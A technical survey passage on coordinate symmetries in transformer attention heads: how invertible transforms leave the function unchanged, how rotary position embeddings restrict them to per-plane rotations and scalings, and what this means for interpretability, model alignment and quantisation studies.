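Some practical methods rely on quantities that depend on the choice of coordinates. A language model generating text stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache, which grows with the length of the text. KeyDiff, a 2025 method by Park and colleagues, uses the cosine similarity between keys within a head to decide which entries to discard. Yao and colleagues do not dispute that it performs well, but they point out that two sets of weights with the same function can lead it to discard different tokens, so the geometry of the keys cannot by itself explain why the method works.

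They also construct a replacement that survives. Let Ω be the average of q q^T over the queries that the head actually produces, and define the distance between two keys by

d(k_1, k_2)² = (k_1 − k_2)^T Ω (k_1 − k_2)

This is the average squared change in score (before dividing by √d_h) when one key replaces the other. Under the free transform, Ω becomes M Ω M^T and the difference between the keys becomes M^-T (k_1 − k_2), so every M cancels.

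The earlier keys show how the transform cancels. If the queries (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally common, exchanging the key (1, 0) for (0, 1) changes the two scores by 1 and −1, so the mean squared change is 1. After the transform, the queries are (1, 0) and (1, 1) and the keys differ by (1, −2). The scores still change by 1 and −1, so the mean squared change is still 1. Adding the same vector to every key also leaves the distance unchanged, because the distance depends only on differences between keys. It does depend on which queries occur, so it describes the head on a particular body of text. When the queries are equally spread in all directions and the keys have equal length, the distance ranks pairs of keys by closeness in the same order as cosine similarity.

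A similar issue arises with sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite each of a model's internal vectors as a combination of a few features. If we transform the vectors by M, a matching change to the autoencoder keeps every feature's activity the same. But training minimises the squared length of the reconstruction error e, which becomes M e, and Yao and colleagues show that only rotations and reflections preserve this squared length for every error. Autoencoders trained on a head's keys or values in two models that compute the same function may therefore learn different features.

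Kim's rescalings, which changed gradient-based rankings of heads, use the simplest possible M, a single number c. Kim also proves how far this can go. If g_Q and g_K are the gradient norms of a head's query and key weights, rescaling turns their combined size into

√(g_Q² / c² + g_K² c²)

which grows without limit as c becomes very large or very small. Each head has its own c, so as long as the gradients are nonzero, some equivalent set of weights produces any ranking of the heads. For example, suppose both gradients have norm 1 in head A and norm 3 in head B. Their combined sizes are 1.41 and 4.24. Setting c = 10 in head A alone raises its figure to about 10 and puts it first.

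Some pruning methods multiply each weight by its gradient, which removes the dependence on c. A general M still changes the individual products, but not their sum over all of W_Q.

### Counting the redundancy

M has d_h² entries, and so does N. The query-key product of one head therefore leaves d_h² numbers free, and the value-output product leaves another d_h². For a model with 12 layers of 12 heads and d_h = 64, the total is

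12 × 12 × 2 × 64² = 1,179,648

Wang and Wang report more than 1.1 million redundant dimensions for a base transformer with 110 million parameters, or about one per cent of the model. Their figure agrees with this count.

We can check the count for one head by using up the freedom to choose M. With d = 768, W_Q and W_K are each 64 × 768 and together hold 98,304 numbers. If the first 64 columns of W_Q form an invertible block, choosing M as its inverse turns that block into the identity matrix. This fixes the block's 4,096 entries as ones and zeros, leaving 94,208 numbers. The set of 768 × 768 matrices of rank 64 has the same dimension, so the remaining numbers contain no further continuous freedom. There would be more freedom if W_QK had rank below 64. For instance, if a row of W_Q is zero, the corresponding row of W_K can be anything without changing W_QK.

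In the usual design, with H d_h = d, the redundant share of the attention weights depends only on the number of heads, H. Across all heads, the query, key, value and output matrices hold 4d² numbers, of which 2H d_h² = 2d²/H are redundant. That is a share of 1/(2H), or about 4 per cent for 12 heads. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* derives the same formula, but its example with six heads gives the share of weights that matter as "11/12 or about 83%". The fraction is right, but it equals about 92 per cent.

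The paper suggests that splitting attention into heads may improve performance partly because a larger share of the weights then has an effect. Its evidence on language tasks comes from models by Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2020) with heads of dimension 32, 64, 128 and 256. The redundant share of all parameters rises from 0.20 per cent at the smallest head size to 7.71 per cent at the largest. On SQuAD, a question-answering test, the three increases in head size improved the F1 score by 0.98, 0.09 and 0.73 points. The paper concludes that most of the benefit comes from increasing the head size to the conventional 64, but that step accounts for only just over half of the total gain. The models also grew from 130 to 218 million parameters, so these figures cannot isolate the effect of redundancy on performance.

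### Separate training runs choose different coordinates

The transforms provably preserve the function in exact arithmetic, and tests on trained models agree, including Wang and Wang's on GPT-2. Kim's rescalings also preserved predictions in GPT-2-medium, GPT-2-large, an image classifier and a 1.1-billion-parameter Llama-style model. But in these tests a researcher applies a chosen transform to one model, so they do not show whether training arrives at different coordinates from one run to the next.

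The alignment experiments of Tran and colleagues (2026) are relevant here because the rise in loss along the straight line between two models' weights depends on the coordinates. The barrier is the largest such rise, measured relative to a linear interpolation between the two models' losses.

Averaging the weights of two models can break a head if the models use different coordinates for its queries and keys. Suppose one model has the matrices W_Q and W_K and the other has −W_Q and −W_K, which is the free transform with M = −I. The two heads compute the same function, but averaging their weights makes both matrices zero, so every score is zero and the head attends equally to all tokens. Reversing the signs in the second model before averaging removes the problem.

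Tran and colleagues froze every layer except those they retrained. After pairing the heads of two models, they searched within each pair for the M that minimises

‖W_Q^A − M W_Q^B‖² + ‖W_K^A − M^-T W_K^B‖²

where A and B label the models and the double bars stand for the root of the summed squares of a matrix's entries. The search starts from the best M that preserves lengths (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) and continues by gradient descent over all invertible matrices. A second search finds N for the value and output matrices in the same way. Neither search uses any data.

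For the six-layer classifiers with a retrained first attention layer, the table gives the barrier left after each step, as a percentage of the barrier between the unaligned models.

| Alignment | Loss barrier remaining |
|---|---|
| Heads paired, no change of coordinates | 62–91% |
| Heads paired, length-preserving transforms only | 10–16% |
| Heads paired, full procedure | 7–12% |

So by this measure, two runs differ mostly in their choice of coordinates inside the heads. Nearly all of the improvement comes from transforms that preserve lengths, which suggests that the runs differ much more in how they orient these coordinates than in how they scale and skew them. The ranges also include models with rotary embeddings, which restrict the search for M to a smaller set of transforms. The ablation aligns queries and keys together with values and outputs, so it does not show how much each pair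 contributes.

The frozen layers give both models the same residual-stream coordinates almost everywhere, so the test isolates the freedom inside heads but is easier than comparing two independent models. The barrier also became negligible when Tran and colleagues retrained all attention layers, or the first attention layer together with its feed-forward layer, except on ImageNet in the second case. When they retrained whole models, the barrier disappeared only on small datasets. It remained on ImageNet and three language-modelling datasets, even after extensive searches over head orderings and seeds. Their procedure does not align the residual stream, so the failure might come from a missing rotation there. The models might also have learned different functions, which no free transform could reconcile.

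### Rotating values to make rounding easier

Engineers use the value-output freedom to compress models. Quantisation stores numbers at low precision, for example with 4 bits, which allow only 16 levels. A simple scheme spaces the levels evenly and sets the spacing by a vector's largest coordinate, so one extreme coordinate causes all the others to be rounded more coarsely.

Rounding the vector (7, 0.4) to whole numbers from −7 to 7 keeps the first coordinate exact but changes the second to 0, an error of 0.4. Rotating the vector by 45 degrees before rounding gives about (4.67, 5.23). The largest coordinate is now smaller, so the step shrinks to about 0.75, and rounding produces about (4.48, 5.23), an error of about 0.18. Rotating back does not change the size of the error.

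Rounding treats each coordinate separately, as ReLU does, so it makes the axes matter, though they don't in the original model. Two sets of weights that compute the same function at full precision can behave quite differently once rounded, so an engineer can choose the better set. Bento and Seabra trace this use of rotations through QuaRot (Ashkboos and colleagues, 2024), which applies randomised rotations of a standard form, and SpinQuant (Liu and colleagues, 2024), which learns its rotations by minimising the quantised network's loss on a fixed set of sample texts.

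Bento and Seabra's method, GaugeQuant, learns the rotations while the model trains. An additional loss term penalises large coordinates, but its gradient reaches only the rotations, so it doesn't change how the weights are trained. Any invertible N would leave the function unchanged, but Bento and Seabra use only rotations because these also preserve weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights. For the values, they multiply the finished rotation into W_V and its inverse into W_O, which adds no computation when the model runs. They don't rotate queries and keys, because rotary embeddings allow too few rotations there to be useful. They also rotate the hidden vector of the feed-forward layers. The activation function there prevents the rotation from being multiplied into the weights on one side, so the model has to perform that multiplication each time it runs, which makes those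 layers take 3.2 to 5.1 per cent longer.

Bento and Seabra tested two models after a short additional training run of about 4 million tokens. The control had the same training without the rotations. The table gives perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better.

| Model | Version | Full precision | 4-bit weights | 4-bit weights and activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Original | 9.24 | 25.62 | 187.8 |
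| | Control | 9.56 | 27.69 | 199.3 |
| | Rotated | 9.56 | 16.76 | 61.2 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | Original | 4.07 | 11.16 | 8.22 |
| | Control | 4.08 | 13.22 | 9.25 |
| | Rotated | 4.08 | 5.45 | 6.73 |

At full precision, the rotated models match the controls to two decimals, as expected if the rotations don't change what the model computes. After rounding, the rotated models do much better than the controls, so the additional training does not account for the gain. Accuracy on five reasoning tests is mixed. With 4-bit weights and activations, the rotations raise the smaller model's average from 39.95 to 42.25 per cent but lower the larger model's from 60.86 to 59.40.

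The perplexities come from a single window of 2,048 tokens, so their exact values are not very reliable. Bento and Seabra also applied the value and feed-forward rotations together in every test, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from attention.

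## Rotary position embeddings divide queries and keys into planes

M can be chosen freely only when the attention score is a direct dot product of queries and keys. Rotary position embedding (RoPE) inserts a rotation between them, so only a small set of matrices M still cancels.

A head needs information about position because, if its scores depended only on the content of two tokens, shuffling the earlier tokens would not change the head's output at the last token. The original transformer adds a position vector to each token's vector at the input. RoPE, which Su and colleagues introduced in *RoFormer* (2021), acts on the queries and keys inside each attention layer instead. Tran and colleagues list LLaMA, PaLM and DeepSeek among the model families that use it.

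### Turning queries and keys by position

RoPE changes the computation of scores as follows.

1. Split the d_h coordinates of each query and key into d_h/2 pairs, for example (1, 2), (3, 4) and so on. Each pair gives a point in a two-dimensional rotary plane.
2. Give plane p the frequency θ_p = B^(−2(p−1)/d_h), where the base B is 10,000 in the original design. The first plane has a frequency of one radian (about 57 degrees) per token, and each later plane is slower than the one before.
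3. For a query at position i, turn its point in plane p anticlockwise through the angle iθ_p. For a key at position j, use the angle jθ_p.
4. Take the dot product of the turned query and the turned key.

The frequencies are constants, not learned weights, and the values stay unrotated.

Let R_i be the d_h × d_h matrix that performs all the turns for position i. Turning both vectors back by j leaves their dot product unchanged, so only the difference in position matters. With Δ = i − j, the number of tokens from the reading position back to the key,

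s_ij = (R_i q_i) · (R_j k_j) / √d_h = (R_Δ q_i) · k_j / √d_h

Moving a whole passage 100 positions later therefore leaves all the scores within it unchanged. A head has a separate query-key matrix, W_Q^T R_Δ^T W_K, for each distance Δ, and the usual W_QK is the matrix for Δ = 0.

### Which changes of coordinates survive

The earlier M with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) changes the query (1, 2) to (3, 2) and the key (3, 1) to (3, −2). Without RoPE, their dot product stays at 5. With RoPE, M can change the dot product. If the key is far enough back for the plane to have made a quarter turn, RoPE turns the original query to (−2, 1), and its dot product with the original key is −6 + 1 = −5. RoPE turns the transformed query to (−2, 3), and its dot product with the transformed key is −6 − 6 = −12.

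To find the matrices that remain free, replace W_Q with M W_Q and W_K with M′ W_K. The dot products stay the same for all queries and keys exactly when

M′^T R_Δ M = R_Δ for every distance Δ

At Δ = 0 there is no rotation, so M′ must be M^-T, as before. Substituting this gives M^-1 R_Δ M = R_Δ, or

R_Δ M = M R_Δ

So M must commute with every rotation, meaning that applying M to a query and then rotating it must give the same result as rotating it first.

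We can cut M into 2 × 2 blocks, where the block M_pr carries plane r into plane p. If R(α) is the rotation of a single plane through the angle α, the condition on each block is

R(Δθ_p) M_pr = M_pr R(Δθ_r)

For two different planes, applying both sides to any point gives a left side that oscillates with Δ at frequency θ_p and a right side that oscillates at θ_r. Sines and cosines of different frequencies cannot agree at every distance Δ unless both sides are zero, so M_pr = 0 and M cannot mix the planes.

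For a single plane, the block must commute with the plane's rotations. Each rotation is cos α times the identity plus sin α times a quarter turn, so the block only needs to commute with the quarter turn. A block with rows (a, c) and (b, e) does this exactly when e = a and c = −b. Its rows are then (a, −b) and (b, a), so it can rotate the plane and scale it by √(a² + b²), but it cannot skew or reflect it.

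A free M therefore has one angle and one positive scale factor for each plane, for d_h numbers in all. When d_h = 128, that is 128 numbers instead of 16,384. When M turns a plane of the queries and stretches it by s, the keys turn through the same angle and shrink by s. Yao and colleagues derive this by treating each point in a plane as a complex number, which M multiplies by a nonzero complex number. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* reaches the same count with a step it introduces as "Handwaving a bit".

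### The full list of free transforms

The derivation covers changes of coordinates inside one head. Tran and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.2 that if two RoPE layers give the same output for every input, their weights can differ only by reordering the heads, rotating and scaling each plane of the queries and keys, and applying an invertible matrix N to each head's values. The theorem requires the same conditions as the matching of heads, namely that the score matrices are never zero and differ between heads at one or more distances, and that the weight matrices have full rank d_h, with d_h smaller than d.

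The proof first uses the independence of heads to match each head with one in the other layer. It then compares their score matrices at nonzero distances, where the different frequencies separate the planes. It can't use the shortcut of setting Δ = 0, because a token is at distance zero only from itself, so the layer's output at that distance determines only the symmetric part of W_QK.

The theorem's formulas have no bias terms and no causal mask, so every token can attend to later tokens. The result probably extends to masked models, because the final token still attends to the whole sequence and d_h consecutive distances are enough to separate the frequencies.

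RoPE does not rotate the values, so a head with d_h = 128 still has 16,384 free numbers in N. Its total redundancy falls by roughly half, from 32,768 to 16,512. In a model with 12 layers of 12 heads and d_h = 64, the redundant dimensions inside heads fall from 1,179,648 to 599,040. All but 9,216 of the remaining dimensions are in the values and outputs.

Because RoPE allows fewer choices of M, two trained models are also easier to align. For a matched pair of RoPE heads, Tran and colleagues' search splits into d_h/2 separate problems, each of which reduces to finding one positive number. Yet when heads are paired but not aligned internally, about the same share of the loss barrier remains with RoPE as without it. The table breaks down the earlier range of 62–91 per cent for this share.

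| Dataset | Added position vectors | RoPE |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 78% | 79% |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 75% | 76% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 91% | 89% |
| DBPedia (encyclopedia text) | 62% | 62% |

These figures would make sense if most of the mismatch came from the value and output coordinates, which RoPE does not constrain. But the experiment does not align the query-key and value-output coordinates separately, and each percentage is relative to the barrier for its own design.

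### A score, plane by plane

Let (q_1, q_2) and (k_1, k_2) be the coordinates of a query and a key in plane p, before any rotation. Turning the query through Δθ_p and taking the dot product gives the plane's contribution to the score, before the division by √d_h:

cos(Δθ_p) (q_1 k_1 + q_2 k_2) + sin(Δθ_p) (q_1 k_2 − q_2 k_1)

The first bracket is the dot product within the plane. The second is the cross product, which is positive when the key lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from the query. If the code rotates vectors clockwise instead, the sine term changes sign. The full score is the sum of these contributions over all planes.

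Every free M leaves both brackets unchanged, because the queries and keys rotate together and the scale factors cancel. The function therefore determines each plane's contribution to the score. Without RoPE, M could move any part of a score from one plane to another.

The way the dot product splits between a plane's two coordinates is still arbitrary. In the earlier example, the dot product is 3 + 2 = 5 and the cross product is 1 − 6 = −5. If M turns the plane by 90 degrees and doubles the queries, the query becomes (−4, 2) and the key becomes (−0.5, 1.5). The dot product is now 2 + 3 and the cross product is −6 + 1, so both totals are unchanged, but the coordinates have swapped their contributions to the dot product. Other angles give other splits. Without RoPE, coordinate 1's contribution to this single score could take any value, but with RoPE it can only range from about −1.04 to 6.04.

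The same contribution can be written as a single wave. If φ is the anticlockwise angle from the query to the key within the plane, and the double bars denote lengths there, it equals

‖q‖ ‖k‖ cos(Δθ_p − φ)

The product of the lengths sets the height of the wave, and φ sets the distances at which it peaks. In the example, the height is about 7.07 and φ is −45 degrees. In the fastest plane, the contribution is 5 when the key is at the reading position, −6.6 when it is two tokens back and 6.2 when it is five tokens back. The individual lengths and directions of the query and key are arbitrary.

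So Elhage and colleagues' conclusion that queries and keys have no privileged basis needs amending for RoPE models, because the architecture privileges a set of planes, though no direction within a plane. It is therefore meaningful to ask what plane 12 contributes to a score, but not what coordinate 23 does.

### Lengths, angles and biases

Yao and colleagues show that the length of a whole key and the cosine between two whole keys are still arbitrary under RoPE, because M can scale each plane by a different factor. For example, in a head with two planes, the keys (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, −1, 0) are orthogonal. Doubling the first plane of the keys and halving that of the queries changes the keys to (2, 0, 1, 0) and (2, 0, −1, 0), which have a cosine of 0.6. Methods that compare whole keys by cosine, such as KeyDiff, therefore still depend on an arbitrary choice of M. The distance that Yao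 and colleagues built from the queries still works, because it was already unchanged by every transform allowed without RoPE, and RoPE only allows fewer of them.

Within a single plane, the geometry of the keys becomes meaningful, because a rotation with one scale factor preserves the angle between two keys and the ratio of their lengths. If one token's key in plane 5 is twice as long as another's and lies 30 degrees from it, both facts hold in every equivalent set of weights. The same is true of two queries within a plane.

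With RoPE, the key bias b_K, which otherwise has no effect, changes the attention pattern if the model adds it before the rotation. It contributes (R_Δ q_i) · b_K to the attention score, a term that depends on how far back the key is, so the zero point of the keys is no longer arbitrary. Together, the query and key biases add (R_Δ b_Q) · b_K, which raises or lowers the score according to distance, regardless of what the tokens are. The value bias remains redundant when the layer has an output bias.

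### Which coordinates form a pair

The architecture requires coordinates to be paired, but the choice of pairs is a convention that differs between implementations. With d_h = 128, some implementations pair neighbouring coordinates (1 with 2, 3 with 4), while others pair each coordinate in the first half of the vector with the corresponding one in the second half (1 with 65, 2 with 66).

We can convert a model from one convention to the other by reordering the rows of W_Q and W_K in the same way and changing the rotation code to match. The planes and their contributions stay the same, and only the numbering of the coordinates changes. Reordering the weights without changing the code generally changes the function the model computes, because coordinates then rotate with the wrong partners or at the wrong frequencies. An analyst who assumes that a half-split model pairs neighbouring coordinates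 would combine one coordinate from each of two different planes, and the resulting contributions would be as arbitrary as those of single coordinates.

### Equal and slow frequencies

The planes stay separate only because their frequencies differ. If m planes had the same frequency, M could mix them. Yao and colleagues show that M's block on those planes could then be any invertible m × m complex matrix, which has 2m² free real parameters. Two such planes would have 8 free parameters instead of 4, and only their combined contribution to the score would be canonical. If the planes did not rotate at all, the block could be any invertible real 2m × 2m matrix, which has 4m² free parameters. Neither case arises with the standard formula, because its frequencies are all different and none is zero.

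However, some come close. The table gives the figures for d_h = 128, which has 64 planes, with two choices of base and text length.

| | Base 10,000, 4,096 tokens | Base 500,000, 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Total turn of the slowest plane | 27° | 1.2° |
| Planes that do not complete one turn | 18 | 29 |
| Final angle between the two slowest planes | 4.2° | 0.26° |

If we exchange the two slowest planes in both the queries and the keys, each plane's content turns at the other's rate. At base 10,000, this makes the angle wrong by at most 4.2 degrees over the whole text, which changes a plane's contribution by at most about 7 per cent of its amplitude. At base 500,000, the change is at most about 0.5 per cent. The two fastest planes, however, drift apart by 7.7 degrees per token at base 10,000, so after 23 tokens they have turned almost half a circle relative to each other.

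Exchanging two planes preserves the geometry within each, so it barely changes the scores if the planes turn at nearly the same rate. A skew distorts that geometry, so the planes must also barely turn. For example, the M with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) keeps the dot product in the earlier example at 5 but changes the cross product from −5 to −12. After a turn of 1.2 degrees, the contribution is 4.90 with the original weights and 4.76 with the transformed ones. After 27 degrees, it is 2.17 with the original weights and −1.02 with the transformed ones. Arbitrary mixing among the slowest planes therefore has little effect on the scores at base 500,000, but at base 10,000 the two planes can only be exchanged or combined in ways that commute with their rotation.

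Both statements depend on the length of the text. At base 10,000, the slowest plane completes a turn in about 54,000 tokens, so two sets of weights that nearly agree over 4,096 tokens can behave quite differently over 50,000. Short texts therefore hardly test whether part of a score belongs to one slow plane or its neighbour.

### Position vectors added to the input

The original transformer's sinusoidal encoding also uses sines and cosines, but it does not divide the queries and keys into planes. It adds a fixed vector p_i to the token's vector x_i at position i, so the query becomes W_Q (x_i + p_i) and the key becomes W_K (x_j + p_j). Their dot product has no position-dependent matrix between W_Q and W_K, so every invertible M still cancels. Tran and colleagues argue that adding the position vectors is a one-to-one correspondence between sequences, so two layers agree on all shifted inputs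 exactly when they agree on all inputs. The same reasoning applies to learned position vectors.

### Does RoPE enlarge the class of functions?

Tran and colleagues also conclude from the smaller set of free transforms that RoPE attention can represent a "strictly larger" class of functions than attention with sinusoidal position vectors or no position information. They offer this as a theoretical reason for RoPE's popularity.

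Both designs have the same number of weights, but RoPE leaves fewer of them redundant, so with d_h = 128 each head's function can vary in 16,256 more independent directions. These extra dimensions don't show that RoPE's class of functions is strictly larger, because a strictly larger class must contain every function in the smaller one. One space can have more dimensions than another without containing it, just as a wire need not lie in a sheet of paper.

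Neither comparison class lies inside the RoPE class. A plain head, which has no position information, has the same score matrix W_QK at every distance. The independence theorem of Tran and colleagues covers both plain and rotary heads, so a RoPE layer that meets its conditions can reproduce a plain head only if one of the layer's own heads has that same constant score matrix. But every entry of a rotary score matrix is a sum of sines and cosines of Δθ_p, which averages to zero over long distances, so the matrix can be constant only if it is zero. Such a RoPE layer therefore cannot match any plain head whose W_QK and W_OV are both nonzero.

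A sequence of one token is enough to show that a layer with sinusoidal position vectors can produce outputs that a RoPE layer cannot. The token attends only to itself, with weight 1. Without biases, the sinusoidal layer outputs W_OV (x_1 + p_1) and the RoPE layer outputs W_OV x_1, each summed over heads, where p_1 is the position vector. When x_1 is zero, the RoPE layer must output zero, but the sinusoidal layer need not.

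Over a limited text length, a RoPE head can still approximate a plain one by using only its slowest planes. With d_h = 128 and base 500,000, the eight slowest planes each turn by less than 5 degrees over 8,192 tokens. Together they have 16 coordinates, so the head can closely approximate a plain head whose query-key matrix has rank 16 or less, but not one whose matrix has rank 128.

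## How trained models use the rotary planes

The architecture fixes the planes, but a trained head doesn't necessarily use each one for an identifiable purpose. Planes would be useful units of analysis if heads relied on a few of them for particular functions and removing those few had a specific effect. Researchers have tested this by measuring queries and keys in each plane, tracing individual heads and removing planes from trained models. Several of their measurements depend on two choices that RoPE leaves open in every plane of every head: a rotation shared by queries and keys, and a scale factor that lengthens one and shortens the other.

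### Measuring how much a plane is used

Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?*, measured the lengths of queries and keys in each plane of Gemma 7B, which has 16 heads per layer and 128 planes per head. They ran the model on ten Shakespeare quotations and averaged over the heads in each layer. The slow planes had the longest vectors on average in every layer, while fast planes had unusually long vectors mainly in the first and last layers. Slow planes also tended to have the longest vectors in Llama 3.1 8B. The values, which RoPE does not rotate, had no such pattern in either model.

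Barbero and colleagues looked at lengths because a plane's contribution to a score cannot exceed the product of its query length and its key length. That product is the same in every equivalent set of weights, but the separate lengths they plotted can differ. Suppose that plane A has queries of length 10 and keys of length 1, and plane B has queries and keys of length 3. Judging by query length, the head uses A more. If we divide A's queries by 10 and multiply its keys by 10, the products stay at 10 and 9 and the head computes the same scores, but B now has the longer queries.

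*How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie, 2026) uses a measure that avoids this problem. For each pair of tokens, it adds the squares of the dot product and the cross product of the query and key within a plane. The sum equals ‖q‖²‖k‖², the squared height of the plane's wave, so the scale factors cancel. The plane's energy is the average of this sum over pairs of tokens. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the energy was almost uniform across the planes before training and concentrated in a range of slow planes afterwards. Its distribution hardly differed between general instructions and school maths problems. So the heavier use of slow planes still appears after the correction, at least in this model. It probably does in Gemma too, since both queries and keys are long in the slow planes there.

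Even the corrected measure can overstate a plane's influence, because adding the same amount to all of a query's scores doesn't change the softmax output. A plane that contributes −30 for every token has high energy but no effect on the attention pattern. The variance of the plane's contribution across the tokens a query can attend to would be a better measure, and is equally independent of the free choices.

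Wu and colleagues attribute the concentration to the training data. They trained a small two-layer model on sequences of noisy numbers in which a hidden value stayed constant for blocks of B positions, and varied B from 32 to 2,048. The average frequency the model used (an energy-weighted geometric mean) fell roughly as 3.02/B. Their theory predicts π/B, the frequency at which a plane makes half a turn over one block. The theory partly assumes this answer, since it excludes planes that turn further and its measure of usefulness keeps rising up to that limit. The experiment is better evidence, though natural text has dependencies of many lengths and so has no single B.

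### Fast planes and attention by position

A few heads depend on the fastest planes, though this is hard to see in averages over heads. In Gemma 7B, Barbero and colleagues found heads in which each token attends almost entirely to itself, and a head in the first layer in which each token attends to the one before it.

The wave formula shows how rotation makes this possible. If the query and key point in the same direction in every plane, all the waves peak at distance 0. If the key is ahead of the query by one step of each plane's rotation, the waves all peak at distance 1. Fast planes help most because their contributions drop quickly on either side of the peak. A head without position information cannot do this on its own, because two copies of the same token get the same score and neither can receive more than half the weight. Rotation can put the peak at any chosen distance in the same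 way. Barbero and colleagues use this as one argument against the common explanation that RoPE helps by making scores decay with distance.

If Gemma uses this construction, its attention scores should be close to the largest value possible for queries and keys of those lengths. For one token in a last-layer head where tokens attend to themselves, the limit was 112.4, the token's score with itself was 96.5, and its score with the previous token was 32.5. In the previous-token head, scores were further from the limit, at 18 to 45 per cent of it.

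This limit is the length of the whole query times the length of the whole key, so it changes with the scale factors of the planes. Multiplying the two lengths within each plane and then summing over the planes gives a limit that does not depend on those factors and is never larger. The alignment is therefore at least as close as these figures suggest, and part of the gap in the previous-token head may come from using the looser limit.

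Jonasson (2025), in *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models*, found a matching angle in Phi-1, a small model trained mainly on code. In the heads with the longest keys in the fastest plane, the angle from the average query to the average key is about 1 radian, which is the angle that plane rotates per position. This angle is the same in every equivalent set of weights.

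### Slow planes and the start of the text

Another Gemma head attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the beginning-of-sequence token. Barbero and colleagues think its fast planes detect the previous token, and they trace this default to plane 119, which turns about 94 degrees over 8,000 tokens.

In that plane, nearly all queries are close to (−4.1, 11.3). The keys of ordinary tokens are close to (11.2, −3.5), and the key of the start token is about (−2.5, 1.3). Before any rotation, the plane contributes −85.5 to the score for an ordinary token and 24.9 for the start token, and these contributions don't depend on the arbitrary choice of coordinates. After division by √256 = 16, the gap is 6.9, enough to multiply the start token's weight relative to an ordinary token by about 1,000.

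The default holds within the model's context length despite the rotation. Across 8,000 tokens, these vectors give contributions between −141 and −85 for ordinary tokens and between 21 and 34 for the start token. The start token's contribution would turn negative beyond about 11,300 tokens, and an ordinary token's would turn positive beyond about 12,100. Barbero and colleagues prove more generally that, in a long enough text, a head with a single plane cannot reliably attend to a chosen token at every position it might occupy.

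They conclude that slow planes carry "semantic" information, because distance affects them least. Wu and colleagues object that a slow plane still encodes distance, only more gradually, and Jonasson's analysis of Phi-1 supports this objection. In one head, a plane that turns 117 degrees over the 2,048-token context contributes about −35 at distance zero. Its contribution barely changes over the first 50 tokens, so it mostly cancels in the softmax. At longer distances it falls further, which keeps attention away from distant tokens where the contributions of faster planes happen to peak together again. Only two of more than 800 tokens, an end-of-text marker and the first line break, had keys that made the plane's contribution positive. These two became attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of attention from almost every position.

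Jonasson derives two conditions for a plane's contribution to stay below its starting value throughout the context. The plane must not complete a full turn, and the anticlockwise angle from query to key must exceed 180 degrees plus half of the plane's total turn. Gemma's plane 119 meets both conditions. Its total turn is 94 degrees, so the angle must exceed 227 degrees, and for ordinary tokens it is about 233 degrees.

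Jonasson calls a plane an outlier if a head's average key in it is longer than 6. In Phi-1, Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, about 30 per cent of planes turn slowly enough to meet the first condition, and these include 92 to 97 per cent of the outliers. Between 66 and 88 per cent of the outliers also meet the second condition. Both conditions are independent of the free choices, but the definition of an outlier is not, because a plane in which a head has short keys and long queries can matter just as much. A threshold on the product of the average key and query lengths would correct this.

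### Massive values in queries and keys

In *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*, Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025) call a single coordinate of a head's queries or keys massive if its size over a text is more than five times the average for that head's coordinates. In models with RoPE, these coordinates cluster in the slow planes, at nearly the same indices in different heads.

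They give four reasons for attributing the clusters to RoPE:

- The clusters sit where the rotation is slowest.
- They occur in queries and keys but not in values.
- They appear in all the RoPE models examined, including Llama, Qwen, Gemma and GPT-NeoX, but not in GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT or Jamba, which do not use RoPE.
- They come in two mirrored groups, one in each half of the vector, as expected if the model pairs coordinates across the halves.

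The free transforms explain much of this. Plane 60 has the same frequency in every head, so training can lead different heads to use it in the same way. Without RoPE, nothing links the coordinates of different heads, so large ones would line up only by chance. However, a head in OPT could have equally dominant directions that do not coincide with coordinates, which a map of coordinates would not show. The comparison therefore shows that RoPE aligns heads with one another, not that attention without RoPE is more evenly spread.

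Rotation alone does not produce the massive values. Jin and colleagues found nearly the same pattern before and after rotation, and they conclude that the values form during training. The nearly uniform energy of the untrained Qwen model is consistent with that conclusion.

Massive coordinates can change without changing the function a head computes. Turning a plane by 90 degrees in both queries and keys moves the large value to the partner coordinate. Rescaling each plane separately, with inverse factors for queries and keys, could even give the head's queries the same average length in every plane and leave all the unevenness in the keys. These changes preserve the product of query and key lengths in each plane, so a corrected definition would apply the factor of five to that product.

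Jin and colleagues also replaced the massive values with the average over the whole set of queries or keys while the model read its prompt. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after this change.

| Task | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 81.3 → 15.1 | 76.9 → 4.0 | 86.6 → 16.1 |
| Finding a code in a short filler text | 100 → 2 | 100 → 9 | 100 → 9 |
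| Judging film reviews (IMDB) | 94.7 → 1.8 | 95.4 → 11.0 | 96.8 → 6.5 |
| Facts about cities | 99.7 → 76.4 | 99.4 → 88.2 | 97.7 → 81.5 |

They conclude that massive values matter much more for understanding the prompt than for recalling facts learned in training. A further test supports this. When the prompt made false claims about cities, such as that New York had become British, the intact models answered questions about those cities at chance level, but the disrupted models did better, as if they had ignored the claims.

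The contrast in the table is less clear than it first appears. Guessing whether a review is positive or negative would give about 50 per cent, so scores of 2 to 11 per cent suggest that the models had mostly stopped giving usable answers. Llama's output on this task also became highly repetitive. The city questions also have two possible answers, so Gemma's 76.4 per cent means it lost nearly half of its margin over guessing. The control replaced the smallest values instead of the largest, which changes the vectors far less. A better test would remove whole planes and compare the effect with that of removing other planes that change the attention scores by a similar amount.

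### Outlier channels in the key cache

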